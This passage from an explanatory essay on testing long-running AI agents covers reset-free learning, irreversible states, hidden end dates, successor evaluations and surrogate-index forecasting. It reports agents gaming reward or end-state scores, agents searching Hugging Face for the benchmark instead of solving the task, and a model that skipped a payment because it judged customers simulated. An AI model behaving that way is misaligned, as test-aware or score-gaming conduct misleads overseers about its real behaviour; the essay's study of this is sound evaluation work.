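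Sharma and colleagues found that an agent's score from a fresh start can conflict with its average reward over training. In a task where a gripper moves a mug around a table, the final policy from a method called VaPRL scored 0.98 out of 1 from a fresh start, while the policy from a standard learning algorithm scored 0.32. But the standard algorithm earned more reward per step over the whole training run, 0.012 against 0.009. They explain that the standard algorithm has an incentive to reach a goal and stay there, while the other methods keep moving away to practise. A tester who averages reward over an agent's life should therefore check that the agent can't earn it by standing still.

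Learning without frequent resets was much harder on some tasks. On a task where a robot arm inserts a peg, an algorithm with ordinary resets scored 1.00, and none of the others scored above 0.02. But where learning succeeded, the policies were more robust. When the researchers started the mug task from unfamiliar positions, the policy trained with ordinary resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while VaPRL's lost 2%.

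EARL still has some resets. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that this leaves open how the agents would learn without them.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, study what happens when an agent can get permanently stuck. They vary a setting, from 0 to 1, that makes mistakes harder to recover from without making the goal harder to reach. In one task, a robot arm moves an object across a table, and a higher setting puts the target closer to the edge. As the setting rose, the share of runs that ended with the object irretrievably on the floor went from 10% to 95% for agents without resets and stayed at zero for agents with regular resets.

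Their four-legged robot is the most relevant example here. Motor fatigue can permanently lock its leg joints, but agents that are reset regularly always start again before a joint fails. A tester who looked only at those agents would not learn that the joints could fail.

To confirm that irreversibility caused the difference, Shaik and Venkataraman built a matching version of each task in which the agent could recover. In the table task, they put a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge just as often, but no run ended permanently stuck. The unlimited voucher fund is the same kind of control.

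They also check whether an agent can recover from a given state. Their "reset oracle" saves the simulator's complete state, searches for a way back to the starting conditions, and then restores the saved state so the run can continue. If the search finds no way back, the oracle labels the state irreversible. They call this a lower bound on irreversibility, but the labels could overstate it, because a search that misses an existing route would label a recoverable state irreversible. The method works only in simulation, because nobody can return a real robot's worn joint to a saved state.

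Researchers studying long-running language-model agents have focused more on long tasks than on what carries over between tasks. Khanal and colleagues ran ten models on 396 tasks, some of which would take a person more than two hours. On software tasks, the models completed an average of 90% of the work on the shortest tasks and 44% on the longest. On document processing, the average barely changed, from 74% to 71%. But every run started in a fresh copy of the workspace, so a file that an agent ruined in one run was intact in the next.

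*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that researchers are generally moving away from single pass/fail checks, which become less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers now score individual steps as well. Step scores help locate mistakes, but they can miss depletion, because each voucher can look reasonable on its own even when there are too many in total.

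### Hidden end dates, end-state scores and successors

An agent that can predict when a test ends can use up its resources just before then. Hiding the end date makes this harder. A fixed daily chance of stopping works better than a random date within a known range. If the test must end between day 80 and day 120, an agent that reaches day 110 can infer that at most ten days remain. With a 1% chance of stopping each day, the expected remaining time is always 100 days, however long the test has run.

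Such tests vary widely in length. About 10% would end within ten days, and 5% would last more than 298 days. Hiding the end date also has no effect on the generous agent, which overspends from the first day, and it penalizes an agent that has a good reason to plan around a deadline.

Another choice is to add the value of what remains to the score. CEO-Bench, for instance, counts only final cash, but it could also add a price for each remaining customer. This method depends on setting the right price. If a customer counts for $100 and an agent can attract one with a $20 voucher, the agent will score best by handing out vouchers in the last week to people who never intend to come back. If the price is too low, the agent will neglect customers as before. The agent can also still use up any resource that the score leaves out without losing points.

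Testers don't need to assign a value to each resource if they have a successor, either a second agent or a person, continue from what the first agent left. They then compare the successor's results with those of an identical successor that starts from a well-kept situation. The October 2026 study of coding agents used this design, with agents doing the same task on their own earlier code and on the developers' code. A successor can run into damage that nobody thought to list, such as a missing password or an angry supplier.

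The result depends on who the successor is. Suppose a new agent takes over the shop's complaints for 30 days after each ten-day trial. If it spends $290 a day, it runs out of money after 26 days when it follows the generous agent, but not when it follows the sparing one. If it spends $90 a day, it doesn't run out after either agent, so the test shows no difference. A very capable successor can also repair damage that the people who will have to take over could not. If those people are known, they are the best successors to use in the test, although their time is expensive.

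### Predicting the long run from early signs

If a long test is impossible, a tester can try to predict its result from several short-term measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine such measures into one forecast:

1. In older data that include the long-term outcome Y, they estimate its average for each combination of short-term measures S and background characteristics X. This estimate, E[Y | S, X], is the surrogate index.
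2. In a new experiment, they calculate the index for each participant from the short-term measures.
3. The difference in the average index between the treated group and the control group is the predicted long-term effect.

Researchers tested the method on a Californian job-training programme whose results they already knew. Over nine years, the programme had raised employment in Riverside County by an average of 6.4 percentage points. They set this result aside and learned the link between early and later outcomes from three other places. After six quarters, assuming that the effect so far would continue gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was too high because the early benefit later faded. The index gave 6.1 points from the same six quarters, but a poor estimate of 1.1 from only one quarter.

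The method assumes that participants in the new experiment are randomly assigned, or comparable after adjusting for their background. It also assumes that the link between the short-term measures and the long-term outcome is the same in the old data and the new experiment. Its most demanding assumption is surrogacy, which means that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures.

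Hidden depletion violates surrogacy. Suppose that, in the shop's past trials, each extra complaint settled in ten days was associated with $40 more profit over the next six months, and each extra dollar left in the fund with $1.20 more. The generous agent settled 30 more complaints than the sparing one and left $2,000 less in the fund. The index therefore predicts that the generous agent will bring in $1,200 less profit than the sparing one ($1,200 − $2,400). If the tester leaves out the fund, the index predicts $1,200 more.

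The link between a measure and the outcome it predicts can also break when someone exploits it. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks predict purchases if the older data come from informative advertisements, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding the time people spend on the site as a second measure would probably reduce the error.

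Without the surrogacy assumption, the Riverside data for six quarters are consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The check of whether the places were comparable also failed at six quarters, even though the estimate was close. So a good prediction in one case is only modest evidence that the assumptions will hold in the next.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also tested a surrogate index, this time in a business, by comparing its predictions with actual revenue over 18 months. From the second month, the two sets of estimated effects were indistinguishable. Choosing whom to target by maximizing revenue over one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

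In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 26 experts representing 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts thought complete reversals between short-run and long-run effects were rare. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

The exceptions look a lot like depletion. They include games that get more money out of players and changes that lower content quality. When Facebook removed several quality rules for a random group of users, most measures of their activity were higher after a month, but after two years these users were less active overall.

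The Netflix result is reassuring for ordinary product changes, but two months is a short period. An AI agent optimized for the short-term measure may also find unusual ways to raise it. In one expert's example, a team learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then sends every user a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60.

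### The cost of testing, and agents that recognize a test

Short tests are cheap, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. But to show by counting failures that fewer than 1% of 90-day runs fail, a tester would need about 300 runs without a failure, or 74 years of operation in total. Simulating the runs or measuring the decline itself can shorten the wait. The NIST handbook includes methods for fitting models to gradual degradation when there are too few failures to analyze, and the shop's voucher log applies the same idea.

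A long test can also be out of date by the time it ends. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies often keep changing a product during a long experiment, so the result reflects a series of versions. Switching an AI agent to a new model can suddenly change the rate of depletion. It makes sense to measure that rate briefly after every update and run the full-length test only after major changes.

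Pricing each stock in money misses any stock that nobody listed. To find those, a tester can use a successor, compare everything recorded before and after the run, and ask the people who work alongside the agent what has become harder. Wrong valuations are easier to handle. The shop can avoid choosing one price by reporting the value at which the ranking changes, about $67 for a settled complaint, and letting the manager decide whether a settled complaint is worth more or less than that to the business.

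It is harder to rule out that an agent recognizes the test. Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs that some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets, instead of solving the task. An agent that knows it is being tested may take better care of resources than it would in real use, or worse care, as when Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were simulated.

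Making the test more realistic helps, but the tester can't be sure that it has worked. A better safeguard is to log the same stocks in real use. If the sparing agent spent $90 a day in the trial and spends $200 a day in its first week at work, the shop should investigate. The agent might have recognized the trial, or the real customers might be more demanding, but the old estimate of 180 days no longer applies in either case.

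### When a short test is enough

A short test is enough if the agent's real job is equally short and starts from the same conditions each time. A program that converts one file in a fresh workspace and then shuts down can use up little besides the money spent on its fees.

The evidence is also sufficient if the tester has good readings of every important stock and none is falling fast enough to matter. Ten days of evidence were enough to pass the sparing agent for 90 days because even a pessimistic estimate of its resource use left a margin. For a stock that settles at a steady level, a test of about three time constants is long enough, since the stock has then covered 95% of the distance to that level. For the motor in the heating example, that takes 19 minutes.

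If the owner can easily reverse the decision and will notice a decline in time, a short test followed by monitoring usually makes more sense than a long delay. The shop could start with the generous agent, watch the fund, and switch agents on day 20 with $4,000 left. This approach would not work for an agent that might delete the shop's customer records on day 20.
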